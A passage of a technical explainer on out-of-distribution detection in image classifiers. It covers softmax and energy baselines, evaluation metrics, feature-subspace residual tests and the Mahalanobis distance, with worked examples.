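# Out-of-distribution detection in neural networks using learned feature subspaces

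## What an out-of-distribution detector decides and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when an input to a trained neural network comes from a different distribution than its training data. Researchers mostly study it in image classification. A classifier learns a fixed list of classes and assigns one of them to every image, so it also labels images of things outside the list, often with high confidence. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *ViM*, give the example of a model that labels an image of a crab "clapping", although its training set contained nothing related to crabs.

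Mistakes like this are not hard to collect. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) started with ImageNet-22K, a very large collection of labelled photographs, and removed everything that belongs to ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class subset that is the standard training set for image classifiers. They kept the remaining images that ResNet-50, a widely used network, assigned to one of the 1,000 classes with high confidence. After a manual quality check, they had 2,000 images, including photospheres (the visible surface of the sun) and verdigris (the green crust on old copper). Because they selected images that fooled the network, the collection shows that confident mistakes happen on ordinary photographs but not how common they are.

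A detector runs alongside the classifier and either accepts an input or flags it. The application determines what happens next. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car that should warn its driver and hand over control when it meets a kind of object absent from its training data.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) noted in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark suite for detectors, that earlier papers had never formally defined OOD. They proposed a strict definition, under which a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability falls in regions where the training distribution has almost none. Photographs of cars are OOD in this sense for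 a classifier of animals. A distribution that partly overlaps the training distribution does not qualify, even though it differs, so the field's everyday usage is looser than this definition.

Researchers distinguish two ways inputs can differ from the training data. In semantic shift, the inputs belong to no class seen in training, while in covariate shift the classes are familiar but their appearance or source has changed. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates semantic shift with a vision system that is shown a bicycle but was never trained on bicycles, and covariate shift with a system that is shown its usual objects at night.

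Both are literally OOD, but most benchmarks ask a detector to flag only the semantic kind. *COOkeD* (2025) counts covariate-shifted inputs as ID because the classifier should be able to classify them, and Zhang and colleagues reason the same way about a blurry photograph of a dog, which is still a dog. This convention was not yet settled in 2022, when *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu) found that some papers dropped covariate-shifted images from the test set and others treated them as OOD. The convention also looks wrong for some applications. A hospital, for example, may want a model to refuse any scan unlike its training scans, even if the disease is familiar. Flagging a scan from an unfamiliar machine would then be correct, though a benchmark would count it as an error. Whether a test image is labeled OOD therefore depends partly on what someone decided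 the classifier should be able to handle.

OOD inputs that closely resemble the training data are called near-OOD, and those that plainly differ from it are called far-OOD. For a network trained on ImageNet-1K, which includes triceratops, the similar-looking T-Rex in the collection of Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues is near-OOD. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane and bird, Zhang and colleagues take near-OOD images from CIFAR-100, which has the same format and source but different objects. Their far-OOD images come from sets of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery.

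The criterion for separating near-OOD from far-OOD sets varies between benchmarks. *OpenOOD* (2022), the suite's earlier version, used the type of shift, with near-OOD sets differing from the training data only in their classes and far-OOD sets also differing obviously in style. For ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 varied classes, Zhang and colleagues found that similarity in meaning no longer gave a clear grouping, and they instead sorted the OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on them. Near-OOD sets are therefore harder on that benchmark partly because difficulty was used to define them.

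OOD detection also differs from outlier detection. An outlier is a data point that differs markedly from the others in a collection, and an outlier detector typically has access to the whole collection, including the outliers. A rare breed of dog, photographed from a strange angle, may be an outlier among the training images of dogs and still be ID. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, similarly argue that an input in a low-density region of the training distribution does not show that the distribution has shifted. Most detectors measure some form of unusualness, so they regularly raise false alarms on rare ID inputs.

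### From an image to a feature, logits and probabilities

An image classifier transforms its input layer by layer. The layer before the output produces a list of numbers, the feature, which has hundreds or thousands of entries in the usual image networks. The final layer turns the feature x into one raw number per class, the logit, by a weighted sum:

l = Wᵀx + b

Here each column of W holds the weights for one class, and b adds a constant to each. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which people read as probabilities:

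pₖ = exp(lₖ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

Each of these steps can lose information. When there are fewer classes than feature entries, many different features produce the same logits. Softmax also loses information because it depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A detector can use the feature, the logits or the probabilities, and this choice limits which differences between inputs it can detect.

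An example with two-number features shows how a feature can retain information that the logits lose, and introduces the linear algebra used in later tests. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs. Its training features are (4, 2) and (2, 4) for two cats, and (−4, −2) and (−2, −4) for two dogs. The four points lie close to the diagonal line on which both numbers are equal.

That line is a subspace, which is a flat set of points through the origin, such as a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional version of these. The projection of a point onto a subspace is the closest point in the subspace. Projecting onto this diagonal replaces both numbers with their average, so (4, 2) projects to (3, 3). The difference, (1, −1), is the part of the feature outside the subspace. Its length, √2 (about 1.4), is the distance from the point to the line, and the other three training points are the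 same distance from the line.

With real data nobody can draw the picture, so the line has to come from a calculation. The covariance matrix is a table that records how much each number varies across the training data and how much each pair of numbers varies together. For these four points, whose mean is zero, it is

[10  8]
[ 8 10]

Each number has variance 10, and their covariance of 8 means that they tend to rise and fall together. An eigenvector of the matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1) gives (18, 18), so the diagonal is an eigenvector, and its stretch factor, or eigenvalue, of 18 is the variance of the data along that direction. Multiplying by (1, −1) gives (2, −2), so the variance across the diagonal is only 2. The principal subspace is the span of the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which are the directions in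 which training features vary most. In this example it is the diagonal, and the residual is the part of a feature outside it.

Suppose the cat logit is the sum of the two feature numbers and the dog logit is the negative of that sum. Both training cats get logits of 6 and −6, and a probability of "cat" above 99.99%. A new image with feature (8, −2) also has a sum of 6, so it gets the same logits and probabilities, and no test that uses only those values could separate it from the training cats. But its projection is (3, 3) and its residual is (5, −5), which has a length of about 7.1, five times the residual length of any training point.

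The example favors feature tests because the network happened to keep a direction that its class scores don't depend on. Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained on cats and dogs may never learn the features that distinguish an airplane, in which case a feature test couldn't detect it either.

### A score, a threshold and two baselines

However a detector works inside, it has the same outer form. It computes an OOD score S(x), a single number that is higher when the input looks less like the training data, and compares it with a threshold λ. Zhang and colleagues write the rule as

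flag x as OOD if S(x) ≥ λ, and accept it as ID otherwise.

Many papers use the opposite convention, where a high score means the input is ID. Negating the score converts between the two conventions. Research focuses mainly on the score, and choosing the threshold is a separate statistical problem. Many of the scores come from post-hoc methods, which work on a trained network without retraining it.

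The oldest baseline reads the probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability, or MSP:

MSP(x) = maxₖ pₖ, with OOD score S(x) = −MSP(x)

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper with coining the name "out-of-distribution detection". MSP can be a useful score even when the classifier is confidently wrong, because it only has to rank OOD inputs below ID ones. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Real digits usually got still higher values, so MSP correctly ranked a random pair of one digit and one noise image 90% of the time. The ranking can also be much less reliable. They trained a network to label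 parts of speech in Wall Street Journal text and tried to recognise words from other sources. The ranking was right 80% of the time on tweets, but only 61% of the time on weblogs, which are closer in style to newspaper prose. Guessing would give 50%.

The second baseline reads the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced the energy score:

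E(x) = −T · log Σⱼ exp(lⱼ / T)

T is a constant called the temperature, and T = 1 is the simplest setting. The energy needs no sign change to serve as an OOD score, since large logits make it low. It is close to the negative of the largest logit, with a correction for the others.

Energy keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax throws away. Take a three-class network that gives one input logits of 9, 2 and 1, and another input logits of 4, −3 and −4. The second set is the first minus 5, so both inputs get the same top probability, 99.9%. Their energies are about −9 and −4. Liu and colleagues found a real pair much like this on a network trained on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, with energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The algebra behind it is short. With T = 1,

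log MSP(x) = E(x) + maxₖ lₖ

For ID inputs the energy tends to be low and the largest logit high, so in MSP the two signals partly cancel.

Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to prefer energy. If one treats the classifier as a model in which the probability density of an input is proportional to exp(−E(x)), then high energy means low density, so a detector can use energy to identify low-density inputs. This argument is weak because ordinary classifier training does not directly fit energy to density. The training loss also depends only on differences between logits, so adding 5 to all the logits of one input lowers its energy by 5 without changing the loss. Trained networks tend to give ID inputs low energy, but only experiments can show how far to rely on this.

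Those experiments gave mixed results. Zhang and colleagues tested both baselines with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. On far-OOD images, energy ranked 89.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 85.2% for MSP. On near-OOD images the two were nearly equal, at 75.9% for energy and 76.0% for MSP. Energy is still a starting point for new methods. *TriScore* (2026), for example, keeps the formula but first subtracts each class's average logit on ID data, because some classes get larger logits whatever the input.

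### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector scores 100 ID inputs and 100 OOD inputs, and its owner sets the threshold so that it accepts 95 of the ID inputs. The result might be:

| | Accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ID inputs | 95 | 5 |
| 100 OOD inputs | 40 | 60 |

The false alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags, here 5%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Here it is 40%, and lower is better. Computing the false alarm rate requires only ID data. FPR95 also depends on the OOD inputs chosen for the test, so the detector's owner cannot know what it will be for OOD inputs that arrive later.

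AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the share of all pairs of one OOD input and one ID input in which the OOD input has the higher score. If the OOD input scores higher in 8,800 of 10,000 pairs, the AUROC is 88%. Chance gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The percentages of correctly ranked pairs quoted above for MSP and energy are AUROCs. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of ID inputs flagged as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the share of correctly ranked pairs.

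AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use, while FPR95 uses only one, so the two can rank detectors differently. In Liu and colleagues' results for the CIFAR-10 network, energy improved FPR95 on texture images from 59.3% to 52.8% but worsened AUROC from 88.5% to 85.2%. Averaged over six OOD sets, energy cut FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised AUROC by just one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%.

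Accuracy is misleading when OOD inputs are rare, as Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out, because a detector that never flags anything is nearly always right. FPR95 and AUROC don't depend on how rare OOD inputs are, but the share of alarms that are false does. If 10 of 10,000 inputs were OOD, the detector from the table would catch about 6 of them and raise about 500 false alarms.

### Which class is "positive"

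The meaning of "false positive rate" varies across this literature because papers differ on which class counts as positive. Most OOD papers, including Liu and colleagues', treat ID as the positive class, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts. The FPR in FPR95 has this meaning. Statistical papers usually start from the hypothesis that the input is ID and call a rejection of that hypothesis positive. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) uses "false positive" to mean a false alarm, where the detector flags an ID input as OOD.

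Papers that treat OOD as the positive class set the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of the OOD inputs, then report the share of ID inputs it flags. For the detector in the table, this might mean lowering the threshold until it flags 95 OOD inputs, at which point it also flags 35 ID inputs. One paper would then report 40% and another 35% for the same detector on the same data, under nearly the same name. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) also uses this second quantity, but calls it FNR@95, a false negative rate, because it treats ID as the positive class.

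Some papers mix the conventions. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, treats OOD as the positive class but measures FPR@95 at the threshold where the detector correctly classifies 95% of the ID data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, defines the metric as the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID but wrongly describes it as a measure of false alarms. Swapping the positive class and reversing the sign of the score leaves AUROC unchanged, so it does not depend on which convention a paper uses.

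From here on, FPR95 means the fraction of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. "False alarm rate" means the fraction of ID inputs that it wrongly flags as OOD, which follows the usage in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) and in statistical testing generally.

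## Testing how far a feature lies from the training subspace

In the cat and dog example, one of the two directions accounted for 90% of the variance in the training features, and the new image stood out because it was far from the line along that direction. The same test can work on a real network only if the training features leave much of the feature space empty.

Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2022), in *Subspace Modeling for Fast Out-of-Distribution and Anomaly Detection*, examined a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. In the layer before the output, each feature vector has 512 entries, but the training features span only 85 dimensions, and 29 directions hold 99.5% of their variance. Two earlier layers needed a much larger share of their directions to reach 99.5%, with 239 out of 256 in one and 463 out of 512 in the other.

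### Neural collapse

Long training produces much of this concentration. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained networks of three designs on seven image collections and continued after the networks classified practically every training image correctly. The training loss can still fall at that stage, because the network can become more confident. They observed four changes, which they named neural collapse:

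1. The features of each class gather at the class mean, so variation within classes shrinks towards zero.
2. The class means, measured from the mean of all features, approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible.
3. The weight vector of each class in the final layer lines up with the mean of that class.
4. The network's decision comes down to picking the class with the nearest mean.

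The first two properties determine where the variance goes. The covariance matrix of the features is a sum of two parts:

Σ_total = Σ_between + Σ_within

Σ_between describes how the class means vary, and Σ_within describes how features vary around their class mean. Collapse removes Σ_within, which leaves only the variation between means. With C classes of equal size, the class means measured from their common average add up to zero. Each one is therefore determined by the others, and together they span at most C − 1 directions. Because the means are equally spaced, the variance is the same in each of those directions. With three classes, for example, the means form an equilateral triangle, which lies in a plane however many entries the feature has.

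Real networks don't collapse completely. Complete collapse on CIFAR-10's ten classes would leave nine directions, but Ndiour and colleagues needed 29. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) describes collapse as a gradual process that starts before the training error reaches zero. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that test features don't collapse the way training features do, so new ID images will tend to lie farther from the subspace than training images. A threshold set on the training images would therefore raise too many false alarms.

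None of the four properties determines where OOD features lie. The test relies on a separate assumption that they fall outside the training subspace, which doesn't always hold.

### A subspace from the classifier's weights

One way to choose the subspace uses only the final layer, which computes the logits as Wᵀx + b. Suppose a vector z satisfies Wᵀz = 0. Then for any number t,

Wᵀ(x + tz) + b = Wᵀx + b

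so adding any amount of z to a feature leaves every logit unchanged. The vectors with this property form the null space of Wᵀ. With N feature entries and C classes, it has at least N − C dimensions. A ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K has 2,048 feature entries and 1,000 classes, so at least 1,048 dimensions of its feature space have no effect on the logits.

Every feature x splits into a part x_W in the span of the class weight vectors and a part x_null in the null space. The two are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of x. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, turned this into the null space analysis score, or NuSA. With ‖x‖ for the length of x,

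NuSA(x) = ‖x_W‖ / ‖x‖ = √(‖x‖² − ‖x_null‖²) / ‖x‖

The NuSA score is the cosine of the angle between the feature and the span of the weights. When the score is low, most of the feature has no influence on the logits, and the test flags the input. In the cat and dog example, the weights point along the diagonal. The training cat (4, 2) has a score of 0.95 (an 18° angle), while the new image (8, −2) has a score of 0.51 (59°).

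To illustrate the danger, Cook and colleagues added strong noise from a null space to an ordinary image. The result was heavily corrupted, but the network could not distinguish it from the original. Wang and colleagues describe such images as resembling nothing in the training set but keeping a confident label. The demonstration shows that such images exist, but not how often they occur by accident.

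The algebra also applies to fewer cases than Cook and colleagues suggest. It is exact when noise from a layer's null space is added directly to that layer's input. To reach deeper layers, they add an image whose activations fall in a deeper layer's null space. This assumes that the network's response to the sum of two images equals the sum of its responses to each. Nonlinear layers don't have this property, so an attacker would have to search for a suitable image.

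They also built NuSA into training by adding the ratio to the loss. As printed, this term works against the test, because minimising it lowers the ratio on training data and the test flags low ratios. Their main experiment treated five of CIFAR-10's classes as known and the other five as outliers, and covered all 252 possible splits. NuSA did better than several general-purpose outlier detectors but worse than three others, including one that measures distances to nearest neighbours. The features came from a larger network trained on all ten classes, so that network had already seen the outlier classes.

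Later work mostly applies NuSA post hoc to the final layer. Zhu and He (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on Subspace Projection of High-Dimensional Features*, instead measured the angle one step earlier, between the output of the last convolutional layer and the weights of the next layer. They trained the network to keep this angle small for ID data. With resized TinyImageNet images as OOD data, the angle alone reached an AUROC of 96.6% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 93.3% for one trained on CIFAR-100.

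NuSA cannot identify out-of-distribution inputs if the weight vectors span the whole feature space, because it then equals 1 for every input. This can happen with 1,000 classes in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), whose features have only 768 entries.

### A subspace from the training data

The training features can define the subspace instead, whatever the number of classes. The test then has a preparation stage, which runs once:

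1. Pass n training images through the network and collect their features, each with N entries.
2. Compute the mean feature μ and subtract it from every feature.
3. Compute the N × N covariance matrix of the centred features.
4. Find its eigenvectors and put the D with the largest eigenvalues into the columns of a matrix U.

For each new input with feature x:

5. Centre the feature: c = x − μ.
6. Project it onto the principal subspace: p = UUᵀc.
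7. Compute the OOD score, which is the length of the residual: S(x) = ‖c − p‖.
8. Flag the input if S(x) reaches the threshold.

Building the covariance matrix takes about nN² multiplications, and the number needed to find its eigenvectors grows as N³. The projection and the residual are perpendicular, so S(x)² = ‖c‖² − ‖Uᵀc‖², and scoring a new input takes only about N × D multiplications. For ResNet-50 with D = 1,000, that is about two million, the same as the final layer needs to compute the logits. The detector stores only U and μ, not the training features.

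Wang and colleagues replace the origin μ with a point chosen so that the logits need no constant b. They estimate the subspace from 200,000 training images.

Under complete neural collapse, the data and the weights would give the same subspace, because the weight vectors line up with the class means. In real networks, the two subspaces differ. The residual detected OOD images better than NuSA did in Wang and colleagues' tests on textures and on photographs of plants and animals.

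Engineers used the residual test to monitor chemical plants and other industrial processes before it was applied to neural networks. They fit principal components to sensor readings from normal operation, then raise an alarm when the squared residual of a new reading, called the squared prediction error or Q statistic, is too large. A large value means that the usual relations between the sensors no longer hold, for example because a flow rose without the pressure that normally rises with it. In a neural network, the feature entries take the place of the sensor readings.

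### Feature reconstruction error

Ndiour and colleagues describe the same idea as compression. One map T turns the feature into a shorter list of numbers, a second map T† turns the list back into a full feature, and the score is the length of what the round trip loses:

FRE(x) = ‖x − T†(T(x))‖

When T projects features onto their principal components, the feature reconstruction error (FRE) is the residual left by that projection. The general form of FRE can also be applied to other layers, use a separate subspace for each class, or replace flat subspaces with curved shapes.

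Fitting a separate subspace to each class helps when classes vary in different directions. A shared subspace has to cover all of these directions, so if dogs vary along some direction and cats don't, a feature that has moved away from the cats along that direction has no residual. Ndiour and colleagues saw classes vary differently in a small digit classifier with three-number features, where one class varied mainly along a single axis. However, each class needs enough training images to estimate its own subspace.

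They tested class-by-class subspaces at three layers of the CIFAR-10 network, with house numbers as OOD images. The table gives AUROC in percent for a flat subspace and for the curved version (kernel PCA) explained below:

| Layer | Flat | Curved |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer before the output | 96.7 | 93.9 |
| Middle layer | 48.5 | 92.4 |
| Earliest layer tested | 77.2 | 98.5 |

The softmax baseline reached 93.4%. The flat subspace was the better choice at the last layer but did no better than chance at the middle layer. Ndiour and colleagues attribute this to the distribution of the features, which they take to be close to normal near the output and more complicated in earlier layers.

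The method also suits visual inspection in factories. In one test, a network trained on ImageNet extracted features from photographs of defect-free products, and a subspace fitted to those features was used to score photographs of good and defective items. AUROC averaged 98.4% over the 15 product categories of the MVTec benchmark, close to the 99.1% of PatchCore, which needs much more computation in its preparation stage.

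### Curved sets of features

A flat subspace can fail to detect an out-of-distribution feature. Suppose the training features lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin and vary equally in both directions. Their principal subspace is the whole plane, so every residual is zero. A new feature at the centre is unlike all of them, but its residual is also zero, so the test misses it. Adding each feature's squared distance from the origin as a third coordinate makes the centre detectable. The training features then all lie in a plane at height 1, while the centre is at height 0 and has a residual of 1.

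Kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA) applies this trick with more general mappings. A kernel function computes the inner product of two mapped points directly from the original points, so the mapping doesn't have to be computed explicitly. The classical version compares every pair of training points, which requires a table of more than a trillion entries for the 1.28 million images of ImageNet-1K.

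Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoided the table by computing an approximate mapping explicitly. Their method, CoRP, first divides each feature by its length, so that only its direction matters. It then computes M new numbers,

φᵢ(x) = √(2/M) · cos(ωᵢᵀx + uᵢ)

with random directions ωᵢ and random shifts uᵢ. The inner product of two mapped features approximates exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which is near 1 for neighbouring points and near 0 for distant ones. The constant γ sets how fast it falls. An ordinary residual test on the mapped features completes the method.

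On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, with M = 4,096, CoRP had an average FPR95 of 48.6% over four OOD sets. The energy score and a simpler version of the method that only divides by length both had 58.4%. Results varied widely between OOD sets. CoRP wrongly accepted 9.0% of texture images, compared with 53.7% for the energy score, but it wrongly accepted 72.8% of photographs of places, compared with 64.9% for the energy score. CoRP needed 0.09 milliseconds per image and 29 megabytes of storage.

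Fang and colleagues compared the curved and flat residuals on ImageNet only after multiplying each by another score. When that score was energy, the flat residual gave an FPR95 of 49.5% and CoRP gave 32.7%, so the mapping clearly helped there. The mapping also has to suit the data. They found that the Gaussian kernel detected OOD inputs very badly without the division by length, and they list the need for hand-picked kernels and carefully tuned settings as a limitation.

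### Dividing by the length of the feature

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, keep the flat principal subspace but measure the share of the feature that lies inside it:

NECO(x) = ‖Uᵀx‖ / ‖x‖

NECO replaces the weights in NuSA with the principal subspace, and a low score again indicates an OOD input. If NECO and the residual test measure from the same origin, NECO(x)² = 1 − (S(x)/‖x‖)², so NECO ranks inputs by their residual divided by the length of the feature. For example, two features with a residual of 5 and lengths of 10 and 50 have the same residual score, but their NECO scores are 0.87 and 0.995.

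Ben Ammar and colleagues justify the ratio with a proposed fifth property of neural collapse: as training continues, the mean of the OOD features becomes perpendicular to every ID class mean. They observed this in two networks trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 and house numbers as OOD data. They use this property and the first two to prove that the OOD mean has a NECO of zero. They acknowledge that the proof covers only the mean. For example, if two OOD features in the principal subspace are negatives of each other, their mean is zero, but each has the maximum NECO of 1.

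In tests by Ben Ammar and colleagues on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, NECO reached an AUROC of 86.6% against CIFAR-100, compared with 85.7% for NuSA and 76.1% for the plain residual. With the two datasets swapped, the residual fell to 46.0%, slightly below chance. NECO and NuSA reached about 70%, and the softmax baseline beat all three with 75.4%. For vision transformers, the team multiplies NECO by the largest logit, so those results don't isolate the subspace's contribution.

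### Choosing directions that separate the classes

Principal components are the directions in which the features vary most, which aren't necessarily the directions that distinguish classes. If features vary strongly with brightness, the principal subspace will include brightness, even though it doesn't help determine whether the animal in the photograph is a cat.

Chen, Lin and colleagues, in *WDiscOOD*, choose directions by class separation. They first whiten the features, which means rescaling them so that the variation within classes is equal in all directions. Then they look for the directions w that maximise

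J(w) = (variance between classes along w) / (variance within classes along w)

These directions, called discriminants, span the discriminative subspace. The directions perpendicular to it form the residual space, where brightness would now end up. Chen and colleagues expect ID features to have plenty of shared variation in the residual space, so they measure each feature's distance there to the centre of the training data. The full WDiscOOD score adds the distance to the nearest class centre in the discriminative subspace.

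On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, the new residual alone had an average AUROC of 86.6% over six OOD sets, compared with 84.0% for the principal-component residual. On a vision transformer, the figures were 93.7% and 92.4%. The two residuals differ in both their choice of directions and their use of whitening, and the whitening may matter more. When Chen and colleagues removed the whitening, the full score's AUROC on ResNet-50 dropped from 87.2% to 81.2%, below that of the principal-component residual. Whitening gives more weight to directions in which training features barely vary, as the Mahalanobis distance does.

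### How many dimensions to keep

The dimension D determines what counts as normal variation. In the cat and dog example, D can be 0, 1 or 2. With D = 0, the score is the distance from the mean, which is 8.2 for the new image and 4.5 for each training point. With D = 1, the residuals are 7.1 and 1.4, a much clearer difference. With D = 2, the subspace is the whole plane, so every residual is zero.

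Real networks behave similarly at the extremes. If D is too small, ordinary differences between ID images enter the residual. Keeping false alarms down then requires a higher threshold, which lets more OOD inputs pass. If D is too large, the subspace includes the directions that would have set OOD features apart.

Neural collapse suggests a D close to the number of classes. Wang and colleagues use 1,000 for ImageNet networks with more than 1,500 feature entries. When a network has fewer feature entries than classes, they recommend between a third and two thirds of N. WDiscOOD similarly uses 1,000 discriminants for ResNet-50 and 500 for the vision transformer. Chen and colleagues tried values from 10 to 2,000 on ResNet-50 and found that too few discriminants hurt performance because class information leaked into the residual space. Performance levelled off once the number was large enough.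 A plateau near 1,000 would make sense because the means of 1,000 classes span at most 999 directions.

Another common rule keeps enough directions to reach a fixed share of the variance. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) tunes this share between 85% and 99% for kernel PCA. The rule can fail badly when a few directions hold most of the variance. In the cat and dog example, the diagonal holds 90% of the variance, so a target of 95% would keep both directions and leave no direction outside the subspace to test.

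Tuning D on OOD examples avoids such accidents, but then the detector is no longer built from ID data alone. Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020) chose the share of variance using TinyImageNet as an extra OOD set in an earlier version of their work, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*. They report that the settings carried over to their test sets, but it is harder to know whether they would carry over to an unfamiliar kind of input.

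### Unusual features inside the subspace

The residual test cannot detect an unusual feature that lies inside the subspace, even with the best choice of D. In the cat and dog example, (20, 20) is far beyond any training cat and (0, 0) is halfway between the cats and the dogs. Both lie on the diagonal, so both have a residual of zero and look more normal than the training data.

The same thing happens with photographs. The plant and animal photographs of iNaturalist had the smallest average residual of Wang and colleagues' four OOD sets, and the residual test detected them worst, with an AUROC of 76.8% compared with 97.7% for textures. Chen and colleagues also found that the residual space did better on textures, while distances inside the discriminative subspace did better on iNaturalist and two sets of scenes. A plausible reason is that an unfamiliar plant has the same kinds of parts as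 the plants and animals in ImageNet, so its feature is a new mixture of directions already seen in training.

More elaborate processing of the residual doesn't help. *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly applies random changes to the part of a feature outside the principal subspace and adds up how far the feature moves. A feature with no residual doesn't move, so it gets the lowest possible score. The paper reports perfect detection on a set of skin images, but the results need checking. For the version without random changes, it gives an AUROC of 99.8% and an FPR95 of 42%, which are inconsistent because an FPR95 that high caps AUROC at about 98%.

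Process engineers deal with the blind spot by also tracking Hotelling's T², which measures how far a reading lies from the mean within the subspace. T² has the opposite weakness. Ndiour and colleagues explain that a network's OOD feature can lie far from the subspace but project to a point close to the training data. For example, (8, −2) projects to (3, 3), the same point as the training cats. Ndiour and colleagues call the two kinds of score "complementary by design".

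## Weighing each direction by its variance with the Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance combines the roles of the residual and T² in a single number, because it divides the deviation along each direction by the spread of the training data in that direction. A shift of 0.5 is then large in a direction where training features hardly vary and negligible in one where they vary by several units.

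### One covariance matrix for all classes

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the version that most later work starts from. The preparation stage runs once:

1. Pass the training images through the network and collect their features.
2. Compute the mean feature μ_c of each class c.
3. Subtract from every feature the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all these differences together.

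For each new input with feature x:

4. Compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean: M_c(x) = (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c).
5. Use the smallest of these distances as the OOD score: S(x) = min_c M_c(x).

This is the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance. Σ is the within-class covariance matrix Σ_within, which shrinks during neural collapse. All classes share one Σ, partly because each class has too few images to estimate its own. A ResNet-50 feature has 2,048 entries, so its covariance matrix contains about two million distinct numbers, and ImageNet-1K has only about 1,300 images per class.

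Lee and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason. Suppose the features of each class follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ_c and the same covariance Σ, and that all classes are equally common. The probability of each class given x is then a softmax of the logits

l_c = μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

which has the same form as the final layer of an ordinary classifier. They reasoned that the features of a trained classifier might therefore be Gaussian too. The inference is weak, because other distributions can produce the same logits, but they had some evidence for it. Assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as softmax on three image collections.

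The same algebra shows what the distance adds to the logits. Expanding the square gives

M_c(x) = xᵀΣ⁻¹x − 2l_c

The term xᵀΣ⁻¹x is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax, but the distance keeps it.

Lee and colleagues added two refinements. They changed each pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance to the nearest class mean, then scored the altered image. They also computed distances at several layers and summed them with fitted weights. The table shows how much each refinement contributed for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as OOD data. ODIN is an earlier refinement of the softmax baseline that also alters the pixels.

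| Score | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.9 | 67.5 |
| ODIN | 96.7 | 13.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer only | 93.9 | 45.5 |
| with altered pixels | 98.3 | 7.7 |
| with several layers | 98.4 | 8.6 |
| with both | 99.1 | 3.6 |

On its own, the distance performed better than MSP but clearly worse than ODIN. The layer weights can also depend on the OOD data used to fit them. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tested the full method on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with photographs of scenes as OOD data. The detector's AUROC on the scenes was 98.2% when they fitted it on scenes, but 43.4%, which is worse than chance, when they fitted it on house numbers. Most later work uses only the last layer before the output.

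### The distance as a sum over directions

Let u₁, …, u_N be the eigenvectors of Σ and λ₁, …, λ_N their eigenvalues. If yᵢ = uᵢᵀ(x − μ_c) is the coordinate of the feature along uᵢ, measured from the class mean, then

M_c(x) = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_N²/λ_N

Since λᵢ is the variance along uᵢ, each term is the square of how many standard deviations the feature lies from the mean in that direction.

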